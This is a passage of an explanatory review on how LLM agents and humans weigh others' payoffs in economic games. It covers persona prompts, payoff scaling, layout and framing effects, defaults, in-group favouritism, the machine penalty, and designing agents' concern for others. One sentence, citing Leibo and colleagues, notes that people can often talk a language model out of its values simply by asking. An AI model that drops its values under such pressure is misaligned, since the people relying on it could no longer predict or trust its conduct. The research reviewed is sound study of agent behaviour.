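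The weight on the environment also fell, from high in the tasks to much lower in the games and almost nothing in the common-pool game. The models put almost no weight on the payoff gap in either setting, whereas many people give up money to make payoffs more equal.

Bad planning can't explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the weights they had estimated from the elicitation tasks to predict what each model would do in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where both models also left their partners with little.

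A near-zero share doesn't always hurt the partner. In the collective-risk game, a selfish model may contribute enough to prevent a loss that would have hit both players. In the common-pool game, taking too much lowers the return on everything the model takes, so even a selfish model has a reason to limit what it takes. Someone who saw only those two games might conclude that the models were fairly considerate.

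People also respond less kindly in games of strategy than in dictator games, probably because of reciprocity. Reciprocity is a weaker explanation for the models' behavior, because some of the scripted partners were generous, and a model that rewarded them should have had a share somewhat above zero.

### What carries over from one game to another

Results from different games are much more consistent with each other than with results from the elicitation tasks. To test this, Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, called personas, and estimated weights for each combination of model, persona and game. They then used the weights and habits from one game, unadjusted, to predict choices in another.

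For comparison, the researchers used a hypothetical agent that has exactly the preferences in its instructions and maximises them almost perfectly. The transferred estimates predicted the models' choices at least as accurately as this benchmark in most cases, and always more accurately when predicting the collective-risk game. They were slightly less accurate than the benchmark when predicting Qwen in the common-pool game, and when predicting Muse in the public goods game from the common-pool game. The collective-risk game was the best source of predictions for both other games, in all three models and on all six measures of accuracy. The researchers suggest that it shares something with each of the others, since contributing is costly, as in the public goods game, and too little restraint leads to a collective loss, as in the common-pool game.

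So an observer can learn about as much from watching a model play one game as from reading its instructions. That is useful to anyone who has to deal with another person's agent and can't see its prompt. But the prompt contained the same instructions in both games, so some of what carried over must be the instructions themselves. The researchers also transferred the decision habits, and a tendency to repeat the last action can improve a prediction even without a stable concern for others. In all three games, the uninstructed models showed almost no concern for the partner.

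### Telling a model what to care about

The personas are short paragraphs in ordinary language. A selfish one, for example, ends with an instruction to choose the option "that leaves you materially best off". The estimates, averaged over the models, were as follows.

| Weight | Instructed | Estimated in games | Estimated in elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
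| Partner's share of the money weight | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Payoff gap, for a persona that likes inequality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Payoff gap, for a persona that dislikes it | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

A paragraph of text can therefore move a model from almost complete selfishness to valuing one of its partner's tokens as much as about thirteen of its own. The model's default concern for others hardly matters by comparison. Finer adjustments are less reliable. Telling the model to give money a weight of one third produced nearly the same behaviour in the games as telling it to use one half, so a user who wants an agent to balance several goals in particular proportions can't rely on instructions to achieve that.

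The persona told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have conserved the stock less than their instructions required, or the common-pool game may provide too little information to estimate the weight well. Taking less from the stock often raises a player's own earnings, so selfish and environmentally minded players often make the same choices. The estimation starts from the assumption that each weight averages one third, so an uninformative game would leave the estimate near one third.

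Researchers also use instructions of this kind to make models behave like particular people. Abels and colleagues report that Saponara and co-authors conditioned models on social value orientation, the measure that McKee and colleagues gave their learning agents as a target, and that this improved the match with human behaviour in a sequential social dilemma. Abels and colleagues also say that evidence is still mixed on whether whole populations of simulated people reproduce human behaviour.

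### One-line personas and the size of the numbers

Much shorter personas can have the opposite of their intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Five models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves in five languages, with 10,000 games in total.

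Two cooperators each received a penalty of 2 and two defectors each received 6, while a lone defector received none and a lone cooperator received 10. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore adds 2 to the player's own penalty and takes 8 off the other's, which is worthwhile if the player's altruism weight is at least 1/4. Cooperating with a defector adds 4 and takes off 6, which requires a weight of at least 2/3. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes neither threshold, so a player with a fixed altruism weight would make the same choices at every scale.

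The first two columns of figures in the table give each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two give the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
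| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and cooperated about nine times in ten at its most cooperative scale. GPT also cooperated more as the penalties grew. A model that placed a fixed value on following a cooperative norm would do the reverse, because it would give up more by cooperating as the stakes rose. Qwen became slightly less cooperative, and the other two models each followed a different pattern. Most of the large changes happened among the smallest numbers, so the models may have been reacting to decimal fractions as much as to low stakes.

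With small penalties, every model cooperated more when its prompt called it selfish, and Qwen and Grok also did so with larger ones. Han and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties and then tell the player to maximise a reward, so a player might read the penalties as rewards. The option labelled cooperation would then pay more whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would get 6 if they both chose the option labelled defection and only 2 if they both chose cooperation. A selfish player who read the game this way would therefore choose the option labelled cooperation, while a cooperative player would choose the one labelled defection.

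The mistake in two of the five languages can't explain the whole reversal. If personas had worked as intended in the other three, the gap could not have exceeded 40 points, but Qwen's was 91. The models may have made the same mistake in the other languages, or there may be another cause. Either way, cooperation rates in this game are a doubtful measure of how much a model cares about others.

Cooperation also depended on the language of the prompt. For each model, rescaling had about twice as large an effect in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models the effect was largest in English. Because the Arabic and Chinese prompts word the goal differently, these comparisons can't show that the language itself makes a model more or less cooperative.

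### Layout, wording and suggested answers

Changing the layout of a prompt should matter even less than changing the units. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same persona, a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each layout. The models cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullet list than with the paragraph.

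The largest difference between layouts was about as big in Claude Haiku 4.5, at 77 points, but it was about 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek-v3.2. Testing only DeepSeek would therefore have missed the effect of layout on the other models.

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against a script that always cooperates, so the model earned 3 points in each round it cooperated and 5 in each round it defected. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so the model must have defected in every round with the table and in none with the paragraph. With the bullet list it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, which means it defected in about a quarter of the rounds.

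These figures are alarming for anyone trying to predict an agent's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about its concern for others. The model's persona included an instruction to maximise its own payoff, and in a repeated game a selfish player can have good reasons to cooperate or to defect. When two copies of the same model play each other, one early defection can lead to many more, so a small change in the first round can become a large one by the tenth. Describing the moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting, made GPT-5.2 more cooperative. Changing how the prompt displayed the game's history had little effect, usually less than 10 percentage points.

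*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a one-shot experiment on 82 models from 11 families. Each model was asked to imagine that everyone alive was choosing between options A and B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. One version of the prompt is worded this way, from the individual's point of view. In the other, the wording is that if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

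Nearly every model family shifted strongly. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. DeepSeek's models went from choosing B 25% of the time to 35%, which could be chance.

Wang and Zhang's treatment of B as the cooperative choice is open to question, because if everybody chooses A, everybody survives, and B helps only the people who have put themselves at risk by choosing it. The first wording states that choosing A guarantees survival, while the second leaves the reader to work that out and uses the phrase "everyone will survive" only next to B. With the second wording, models that reasoned in writing before answering chose B in 25% of trials, compared with 81% for the rest. These were different models, so the reasoning may not explain the gap. Still, a good part of the framing effect may come from models that answered before working out the rules.

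An interface can also influence an agent by giving it a default answer. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models in two four-player games. Each player chooses between 0 and 30 tokens, either to take from a shared resource or, in the second game, to contribute towards a benefit that the group gets only if contributions reach 60. The prompt named a default value and added one of four sentences about it. The researchers measured how much the probability of choosing the default increased, on a scale where 1 means it went from impossible to certain.

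| What the prompt says about the default | Taking game | Contributing game |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, and the player can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| It is pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| It is only shown, and the player should select any number they prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Individual models varied more than the averages show. When the default was to take 26 tokens, which is the best choice for neither the player nor the group, Qwen3.5 9B chose it with a probability of 0.27 under the first sentence, 0.90 under the second and zero under the third. All three sentences tell the player that it can choose another number.

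If the models had cared about the group, they should have resisted harmful defaults more than helpful ones, but in the taking game the most permissive sentence weakened the effect of both about equally. A model's readiness to follow defaults also depended on the game. Under the first sentence, GPT-5.4 followed defaults readily in the taking game and hardly at all in the contributing game, while Llama 3.3 followed them much more in the contributing game than in the taking game.

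People also follow defaults. In an earlier experiment, Montero-Porras and co-authors found that a default changed how much participants took at first, and that the effect faded over later rounds once the default was gone. The models made only one choice each, so it is unclear whether their response would fade too. The researchers also switched off written reasoning in the GPT models, because they needed to read the probabilities of the answers directly.

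### Groups and what their members do

Unlike the changes described so far, those in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) alter the social situation itself. Eight agents, all running the same model, received arbitrary group names such as Blue and Gold and spent ten rounds dividing points between members of the two groups. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, in which Chen varied whether it could see the group names and the record of earlier rounds. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

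Earlier studies had found that models favour their own group based on a name alone. The agent in those studies divided points between two others and could keep none, so favouritism didn't reduce its own payoff. Chen ran that version and another in which the agent could keep points for itself. Among the twelve models with a large effect in the first version, the median advantage for the agent's own group fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 when the agent could keep points. In one model, deleting a sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way cut the number of all-or-nothing divisions by about half.

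Agents' behaviour depended more on what they had seen others do. When giving had a cost, a record of ten rounds in which each group had favoured itself raised favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. When Chen wrote the record so that both groups treated everyone equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the record showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent did the same in all fifteen models.

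The record also changed how generous the agents were overall. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without it, depending on the model, but all but two of the models kept fewer than three with it. A fixed altruism weight can't produce that change, since the options and payoffs were the same either way. The students in Changchun likewise gave more after seeing other people's largest gifts.

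Agents in the stronger models also responded to how individuals had behaved. When a member of their own group had been stingy and a member of the other group generous, agents in eleven models favoured the generous one, while those in the four smallest models stayed with their group. Favouring the generous member is hard to call mere sensitivity to words, because a sensible person would use the same information.

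Prompt wording still affected the results. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the record's 3.8-point effect in GPT-4.1 mini. In the nine stronger models, the effect appeared under all four wordings that Chen tried, although its size varied.

### Unstable values or something else

These results could mean that a model's concern for others really changes from one prompt to the next, but there are other explanations. In Han and colleagues' data, the effect of a situation depends heavily on the model. Differences in how individual models responded to payoff scale accounted for three times as much variation as the overall effect of scale, and in six of the ten pairs of models, the response curves tended to move in opposite directions. Models' cooperativeness rankings at one scale would therefore be a poor guide to their rankings at another.

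Poor measurement explains part of this. Some models probably misread penalties as rewards, and others may have missed that option A was always safe. If a model misunderstood the game, its choice isn't evidence about its values. But misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for Abels and colleagues' main result. They allowed for random choices and short-sighted planning, and the gap between tasks and games remained in the last round, where the choice is about as simple as in many of the elicitation tasks. They used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, however, so presentation could still explain part of the gap.

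Imitation of human writing would explain that gap. The text that models learn from must contain many generous answers to survey-like questions about dividing money with a stranger. A game with endowments, rounds and a payoff rule looks more like a textbook exercise, where the usual answer is to maximise one's own payoff. Kirshner and co-authors (2025), whom Abels and colleagues cite, describe models as prosocial when a task is simple and "cold-hearted" when it is complex. That description fits the imitation account, but it fits an account based on complexity alone just as well. Abels and colleagues propose to separate the two explanations by varying the number of competing goals without changing how the prompt presents the outcomes.

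Imitation also predicts that models should respond to framing roughly as people do, and sometimes they do. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels in which different framings of the prisoner's dilemma affected models in much the same direction as people. But if models are imitating people, some of them exaggerate people's responses. Montero-Porras and colleagues also cite Cherep and co-authors, who found that models can respond to nudges much more strongly than people. Changing the size of the stakes makes little difference to how people share, yet it raised Grok's cooperation rate from 27% to 91%.

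A more favourable reading is that models respond sensibly to their situation, as people with stable motives do when norms change. Chen's results support this reading, because the agents favour their group only when its members favour each other, and trust a generous outsider over a stingy insider. This is roughly what Krupka and Weber's theory predicts for people. But a model that responds sensibly should also show selective robustness by ignoring changes that carry no social information, such as a switch from a paragraph to a bullet list. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed that test badly.

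Most of these models therefore do not seem to have a fixed concern for others, at least in the sense in which a student in Zurich had one from February to May. A model's behaviour stays fairly constant under the same detailed instructions. Under a different prompt, the same model can be nearly selfless or nearly selfish, so a designer who has tested an agent under one prompt knows little about how it will behave under another.

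More capable models may be steadier, but there is little evidence for this. Most of the models in these studies are small, cheap or a generation old, but GPT-5.2 failed the layout test when it was a leading model. Only Chen tested any that are close to the current best. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided points almost exactly evenly between the groups, whether or not they could see the names and the record, and Astra did so under all four wordings. These results are some evidence of a stable commitment to equal treatment, but Astra shifted strongly towards its own group when Chen gave it a scripted record in which each group favoured itself.

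## How people treat machine partners

Economists have estimated people's altruism weights almost entirely from games between people, and these weights often fail to predict how people treat machines. A designer could use them for this if concern for others were a fixed preference over payoffs, because the payoffs do not depend on who the other player is. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review the evidence and find that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, which researchers call the machine penalty.

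In the nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), people cooperated less with AI partners than with humans, even though they trusted the AI. Their lower cooperation therefore does not seem to come from expecting the machine to defect, which would have been a good reason to defect too. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and co-authors, who sometimes misinformed players about whether their partner was a person or a bot. The bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players knew they were bots.

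Not every experiment finds a penalty for machine partners. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was human or artificial. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 and could chat with it, and cooperation rates were high. Designers therefore need to know what causes the penalty.

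### A selfless partner and a fair one

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, compared three kinds of machine partner. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, the players sent each other two messages.

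The machine partners were copies of GPT-4 with different instructions. The selfless agent was told to care about both players' payoffs, and the selfish agent only about its own. The fair agent was told to care about fairness and both payoffs, but to favor itself somewhat. The table gives results for the half of the students who knew whether their partners were people or machines.

| Partner | Partner broke an agreement to cooperate | Student broke an agreement to cooperate | Students' cooperation rate, compared with human partners |
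|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 45% | 45% | |
| Fair agent | 10% | 57% | 3.8 points lower |
| Selfless agent | 0% | 68% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% | 26.5 points lower |

Only the difference for the fair agent was small enough to be due to chance.

Students cooperated less readily with the selfless agents, which always kept their word, than with each other, although they broke almost half their agreements with each other. They did so despite rating the agents far more trustworthy than their fellow students (2.4 against −0.6, on a scale from −3 to 3). This result is the hardest to reconcile with a fixed altruism weight. Someone who cooperates with a cooperating partner gives up 10 points and gives the partner 60, which requires a weight of at least 1/6. If the partner defects, the cooperator gives up 30 points and gives the partner 40, which requires a weight of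 at least 3/4. Someone with a fixed weight should therefore cooperate at least as readily with the agents as with the students. Inequity aversion predicts the same, and so does reciprocity if people see the agents' cooperation as kind.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents succeeded because, like people, they cooperated but would stop when cooperation looked one-sided. Students who played with fair agents also gave the highest estimates of how much other students had cooperated, and these estimates predicted a student's own cooperation better than anything else. That fits an explanation based on norms. But the experiment does not show that breaking an occasional promise makes an agent more effective, because the three agents also differed in what they wrote and how clever they seemed.

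The comparison is also flawed because the students who knew they were playing fair agents were in Xi'an, while those who played the other known partners were in Kunming. The 3.8-point difference is uncertain enough that the true difference could be as large as 13 points. The other half of the experiment, in which students knew only that a partner might be a person or a machine, is more reassuring. Its human and fair-agent sessions both took place in Xi'an, and the difference between them was 2.2 points.

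Even so, the students did not treat fair agents quite like people. They broke 57% of their agreements with them, compared with 45% of their agreements with each other. The overall cooperation rates were similar partly because students reached agreements with fair agents more often.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that a designer could measure a separate weight for machines once and use it everywhere. They recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the *Algorithm exploitation* experiments. Each person played one game, either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

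In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player, or trust the second player. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The machine cooperated exactly as often as people had in the same role.

| Share who cooperated | Japan: human partner | Japan: machine partner | US: human partner | US: machine partner |
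|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second players in the trust game provide the clearest test because they already knew that their partner had cooperated. Americans in this role reciprocated less than half as often with a machine as with a person. As first players, however, they trusted machines at least as much as people, so they seem to have expected machines to cooperate without feeling much need to cooperate in return.

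Karpus and colleagues also asked players how guilty they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. Among those who had taken advantage of a cooperative machine, the average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had taken advantage of a person averaged 1.5, while Japanese players felt about equally guilty in both cases. This difference in guilt may explain the difference in behaviour, but the evidence is only correlational. The ratings also come only from people who had exploited their partner, and those who would have felt guiltiest had probably cooperated.

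These results don't establish that Japanese people treat humans and machines alike. Japanese second players repaid machines 10 percentage points less often than they repaid people, and Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one they observed across the two games. There is better evidence that the penalty for machines is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the trust game. The Japanese data also date from 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

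The machine's points in these games benefited nobody, so an American who took 100 points instead of 70 took nothing from any person. Someone with a strong, stable concern for other people would do the same. On this reading, the generosity of the Japanese is harder to explain than the Americans' behaviour.

### Who gets the machine's money

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, examined the instructions of 160 experiments to find out what participants knew about the machine's earnings. In 132 of them, the instructions gave no information. In the rest, the money went to the machine's programmer, to an uninvolved person, to the machine itself or to nobody.

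They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people to compare these arrangements. Decision-makers made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. Some played a dictator game, while others chose after the partner had done something kind or unkind. Von Schenk and colleagues used these choices to estimate a version of Charness and Rabin's formula.

| Who received the partner's earnings | Earlier experiments | Generous choices | Weight on the partner's payoff when ahead |
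|---|---|---|---|
| A human partner | | 30% | 0.35 |
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 24% | 0.25 |
| An uninvolved person | 7 | 24% | 0.24 |
| The machine | 14 | 13% | about 0 |
| Nobody | 5 | 9% | about 0 |
| Participants were not told | 132 | 14% | about 0 |

Generous choices fell by about 6 percentage points when a machine stood between the giver and the person who received the money, and by about another 15 points when nobody received it. Most of the apparent indifference to machines in this experiment is therefore reluctance to give money to no one. Reciprocity followed the same pattern and disappeared when no person benefited.

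The smaller drop can still change whether a player repays trust. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, repaying trust is worth 70 to the second player, and keeping everything is worth $100(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the weight the player puts on the partner's payoff when ahead. The player repays if $\rho$ is at least 0.3. The average weight is above this threshold for a human partner but below it for a machine that earns money for a person.

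Participants who did not know where the machine's earnings went apparently found it convenient to believe that their selfishness hurt nobody. After playing, 42% of them said that the money went to no one. Von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 other people who had no money at stake, and only 18% of them thought so.

Most of the literature on the machine penalty is hard to interpret because the experiments don't specify who gets the machine's earnings. Low cooperation may mean that people care less about machines, or that they think nobody gets the money. High cooperation is also ambiguous, since people may be thinking of a company or a programmer behind the machine. Outside the laboratory, somebody usually profits from a machine's success, so experiments in which nobody does may exaggerate how badly people will treat commercial agents.

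People sometimes cooperate less with a machine than with a human even when a human benefits from the machine's earnings. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. They cooperated with it as often as with other humans in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but less often when the game repeated. They were also more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate. A model based only on whose money is at stake would not predict this difference between one-shot and repeated games.

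### Giving when nobody benefits

Economists first used computer players to remove social preferences from their experiments. If a person contributes to a public good shared only with computers, the contribution can't reflect concern for anyone else's welfare. It must have another cause, which may also be present when the other players are human.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) used this method in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. Many people in public goods games contribute more when others do, which economists usually take as a sign of fairness. The researchers found the same pattern, and the same division into matchers and free riders, when people knew they were playing with computers. How people played with computers correlated with how they played with humans, and those who misunderstood how to earn the most money contributed more.

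Researchers concluded that much apparent generosity in public-goods games comes from confusion. A player who wrongly thinks that contributing earns them more money when others also contribute will match other people's contributions, just as a fair-minded player would. The standard comprehension questions did not reliably identify such players.

One reply is that confusion explains only part of what people contribute. If people give more with humans than with computers, confusion about the payoffs can't account for the difference. Houser and Kurzban made this comparison in 2002 and attributed about half of contributions to confusion. *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024) reports that players who received extra training contributed more with humans than with computers. The mix of player types also differed between human and computer partners.

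Confusion is also less likely when the choice is simple. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, only 3% to 5% of participants made the generous choice when it benefited no person and did not increase the total payoff. With human partners, about 30% of choices were generous. The criticism therefore weakens estimates from public goods games more than estimates from simple divisions of money.

Another reply is that people who give to computers may understand the game. Karpus and colleagues' players had all passed a test on the payoffs, and choosing between 70 and 100 points is not difficult. Yet 56% of Japanese second players and 34% of American ones gave up 30 points with a machine partner, even though this benefited no one. Some people seem to apply their usual norms of decent behaviour to machines, just as most people in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiment waited at red lights that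 protected nobody. If so, subtracting contributions to computers from contributions to people removes some norm-following along with the confusion, and makes people look less cooperative than they are.

### Which machines people choose

In most of these experiments, people had to play with whatever partner they got. Outside the laboratory they can often switch to another agent or do the work themselves. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this choice in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*. They had 501 people play the game Coins with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns a point for each coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

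After a round, participants could choose to play the next one with the same agent or alone. An agent's perceived warmth and competence predicted this choice better than participants' scores with it. Engineers who select agents only by their scores with people may therefore end up with one that people avoid.

Perceptions of an agent can depend on things unrelated to how it plays. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found that labelling an AI partner with a gender changed how people cooperated with it, and that their biases were similar to those people show towards men and women.

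In Wang and colleagues' study, students found the selfless agents more likeable than the fair ones but broke more of their agreements with them. If people could choose their partner, some might pick the selfless agent because they enjoy working with it, and others because it is easy to exploit. Both groups would make the same choice, so a designer also has to observe how people treat the agent afterward.

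### Predicting cooperation in a mixed group

Suppose a designer wants to predict whether someone will contribute to a public good shared by people and machines. Each contributed token returns $m$ tokens to every member of the group. If the person puts altruism weight $w$ on each of $h$ other people and weight $v$ on each of $k$ machines, they contribute when

$$m(1 + wh + vk) \geq 1.$$

In a group of four with $m = 0.4$, a person with $w = 0.6$ contributes when the other three members are people, because the left side is 1.12. If a machine whose earnings go to nobody replaces one of the three, $v$ is zero and the left side falls to 0.88, so the person stops contributing, even though every payoff in the game is the same as before.

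von Schenk and colleagues' estimates imply that an average person who is ahead gives a machine with a human beneficiary about 0.6 times the altruism weight they give a human partner. In this example, $v$ would be 0.36. The left side would then be about 1.02 with one such machine, so the person would still contribute, but it would fall to about 0.93 with two.

A model for mixed groups therefore has to specify who receives each machine's earnings, or what people believe about this when they don't know. It needs a separate estimate of how people treat machines in the country where the designer will use it. It must also allow for misunderstanding, especially if the estimates come from public goods games.

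Expectations and norms need their own terms, because changing $v$ alone can't explain why students treated a fair agent better than a selfless one. Cooperation may also depend on what people can observe. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people saw only anonymous feedback about the whole group, the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation, but whether partners were labelled human or AI did not. A penalty measured in pairs may therefore be too large for a group in which nobody can see who did what.

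The rules of a group can also affect cooperation with people and with machines differently. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but only allowing both removed the machine penalty. The combination was inefficient when players assumed their partners were human, so a designer who had tested it only in groups of people would probably have rejected it.

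## Whether to build in a fixed concern or one that responds to the situation

Designers of an agent that cooperates with people face two separate decisions: how the agent should predict people and what it should care about itself. People's generosity depends on the options, the wording and the partner, so an agent that predicts everybody with one fixed weight on others' payoffs will often be wrong. The agent's own concern for others need not shift in the same ways. A judge may know that witnesses answer differently when a lawyer rephrases a question, and still try to reach the same verdict under either phrasing. Even if every person had one fixed weight, a designer might still want an agent to behave differently when it sells cars than when it looks after a patient.

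### What people want and how much they care about each other

The two decisions are connected in one respect, because an agent that cares about people has to work out what they want. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each person in a group of $n$ maximises

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is what person $i$ wants for themselves and $w_i$ is their altruism weight.

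Suppose Bob and Ann share a kitchen, and Bob keeps the onions away from Ann, who needs them for soup. Bob may like having onions, or he may want Ann to fail. An agent that helps him should fetch more onions if he likes them, but if he wants Ann to fail, he has no use for them and fetching them would only hurt her. An observer who has seen only this pair can't tell which motive he has. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that agents built on estimates that mix up the two motives can work against people.

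They solve this by watching each person in more than one group. If Bob next cooks with Cara, who makes salad, and he takes the lettuce but ignores the onions, spite explains his behaviour better than a taste for onions does. They prove that observing each person in two sufficiently different groups is enough to recover what everyone wants, up to a constant, even if the observer doesn't know the altruism weights. Adding one person to the pool can be enough to form these groups.

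The proof assumes that Bob gives Ann's payoff the same weight as Cara's. If he dislikes Ann and likes Cara, the observer may mistake a difference in affection for a difference in taste. People do weigh some partners' payoffs more than others', and the difference is especially large between humans and machines, so an agent that learns about people by watching them interact with each other may misjudge how they will treat it.

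### The case for a fixed concern

A fixed altruism weight is easy to inspect. An auditor can read the number, and anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate what the agent should do. It is also hard to talk the agent out of its altruism, because a message can't change a number in its code, although a partner can still lie about the payoffs that the number multiplies. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) favours a responsive design but acknowledges that people can often get a language model to drop its values simply by asking.

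Another argument is that a general preference saves effort. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, develop it in a model of evolution. They work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. In their model, players survive according to their own payoffs, but what they try to maximise is their own payoff plus $w$ times their partner's. Each player $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$ and gets

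$$\pi_i = a_i(\kappa a_j + m - a_i),$$

where $m$ is a positive constant and $\kappa$ is how much the partner's effort $a_j$ helps (or harms, if $\kappa$ is negative).

Earlier economists had found that if players can see each other's weights, evolution leads to a weight of $w = \kappa/(2-\kappa)$. With $m = 1$ and $\kappa = 1/2$, the weight is 1/3. Two such altruists each put in 0.75 and earn 0.469, while two selfish players each put in 0.67 and earn 0.444. Altruism helps here because partners can see it, and a partner who knows that an altruist will work hard gains more from working hard too. When $\kappa$ is −1/2, the stable weight is −0.2, and two spiteful players earn 0.156 each, compared with 0.160 for two selfish ones.

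DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that these results leave out players who ignore their partner's preferences and always choose the same effort. Once such players can evolve, altruism is no longer the only stable outcome. If calculating the best response to each partner lowers a player's fitness even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always choose the effort that two selfish players would choose.

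The result changes when players face several games. A player who stores a separate action for each game incurs a penalty $\epsilon_P$ for each different action. A player with a general preference incurs $\epsilon_P$ once, for the weight, plus a small penalty $\epsilon_R$ for calculating what to do. In some of the simulations, $\epsilon_P$ was 0.002 and $\epsilon_R$ was 0.00001, so the total penalty was 0.004 for storing two actions and 0.00201 for a general preference. With ten games, the penalty for storing ten actions would be 0.02, while the penalty for a general preference would still be 0.00201.

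The simulations used two games and populations of ten players. When $\epsilon_P$ was high enough, the players almost always ended up with a single weight on their partner's payoff, except when the games were very similar or one of them was rare. In those cases, a single fixed action did better.

This is a good reason to expect general preferences in agents that face many kinds of situation, but a weaker reason to build them in. The researchers chose $\epsilon_P$ to be just high enough for the general preference to win, which made it 100 to 200 times as large as $\epsilon_R$. They admit that this may look unrealistic, but reply that a player has to learn to calculate only once, while recognising contexts takes new effort for each one. A large language model has already learned how people behave in a great many situations, so adding one more rule probably takes little extra learning.

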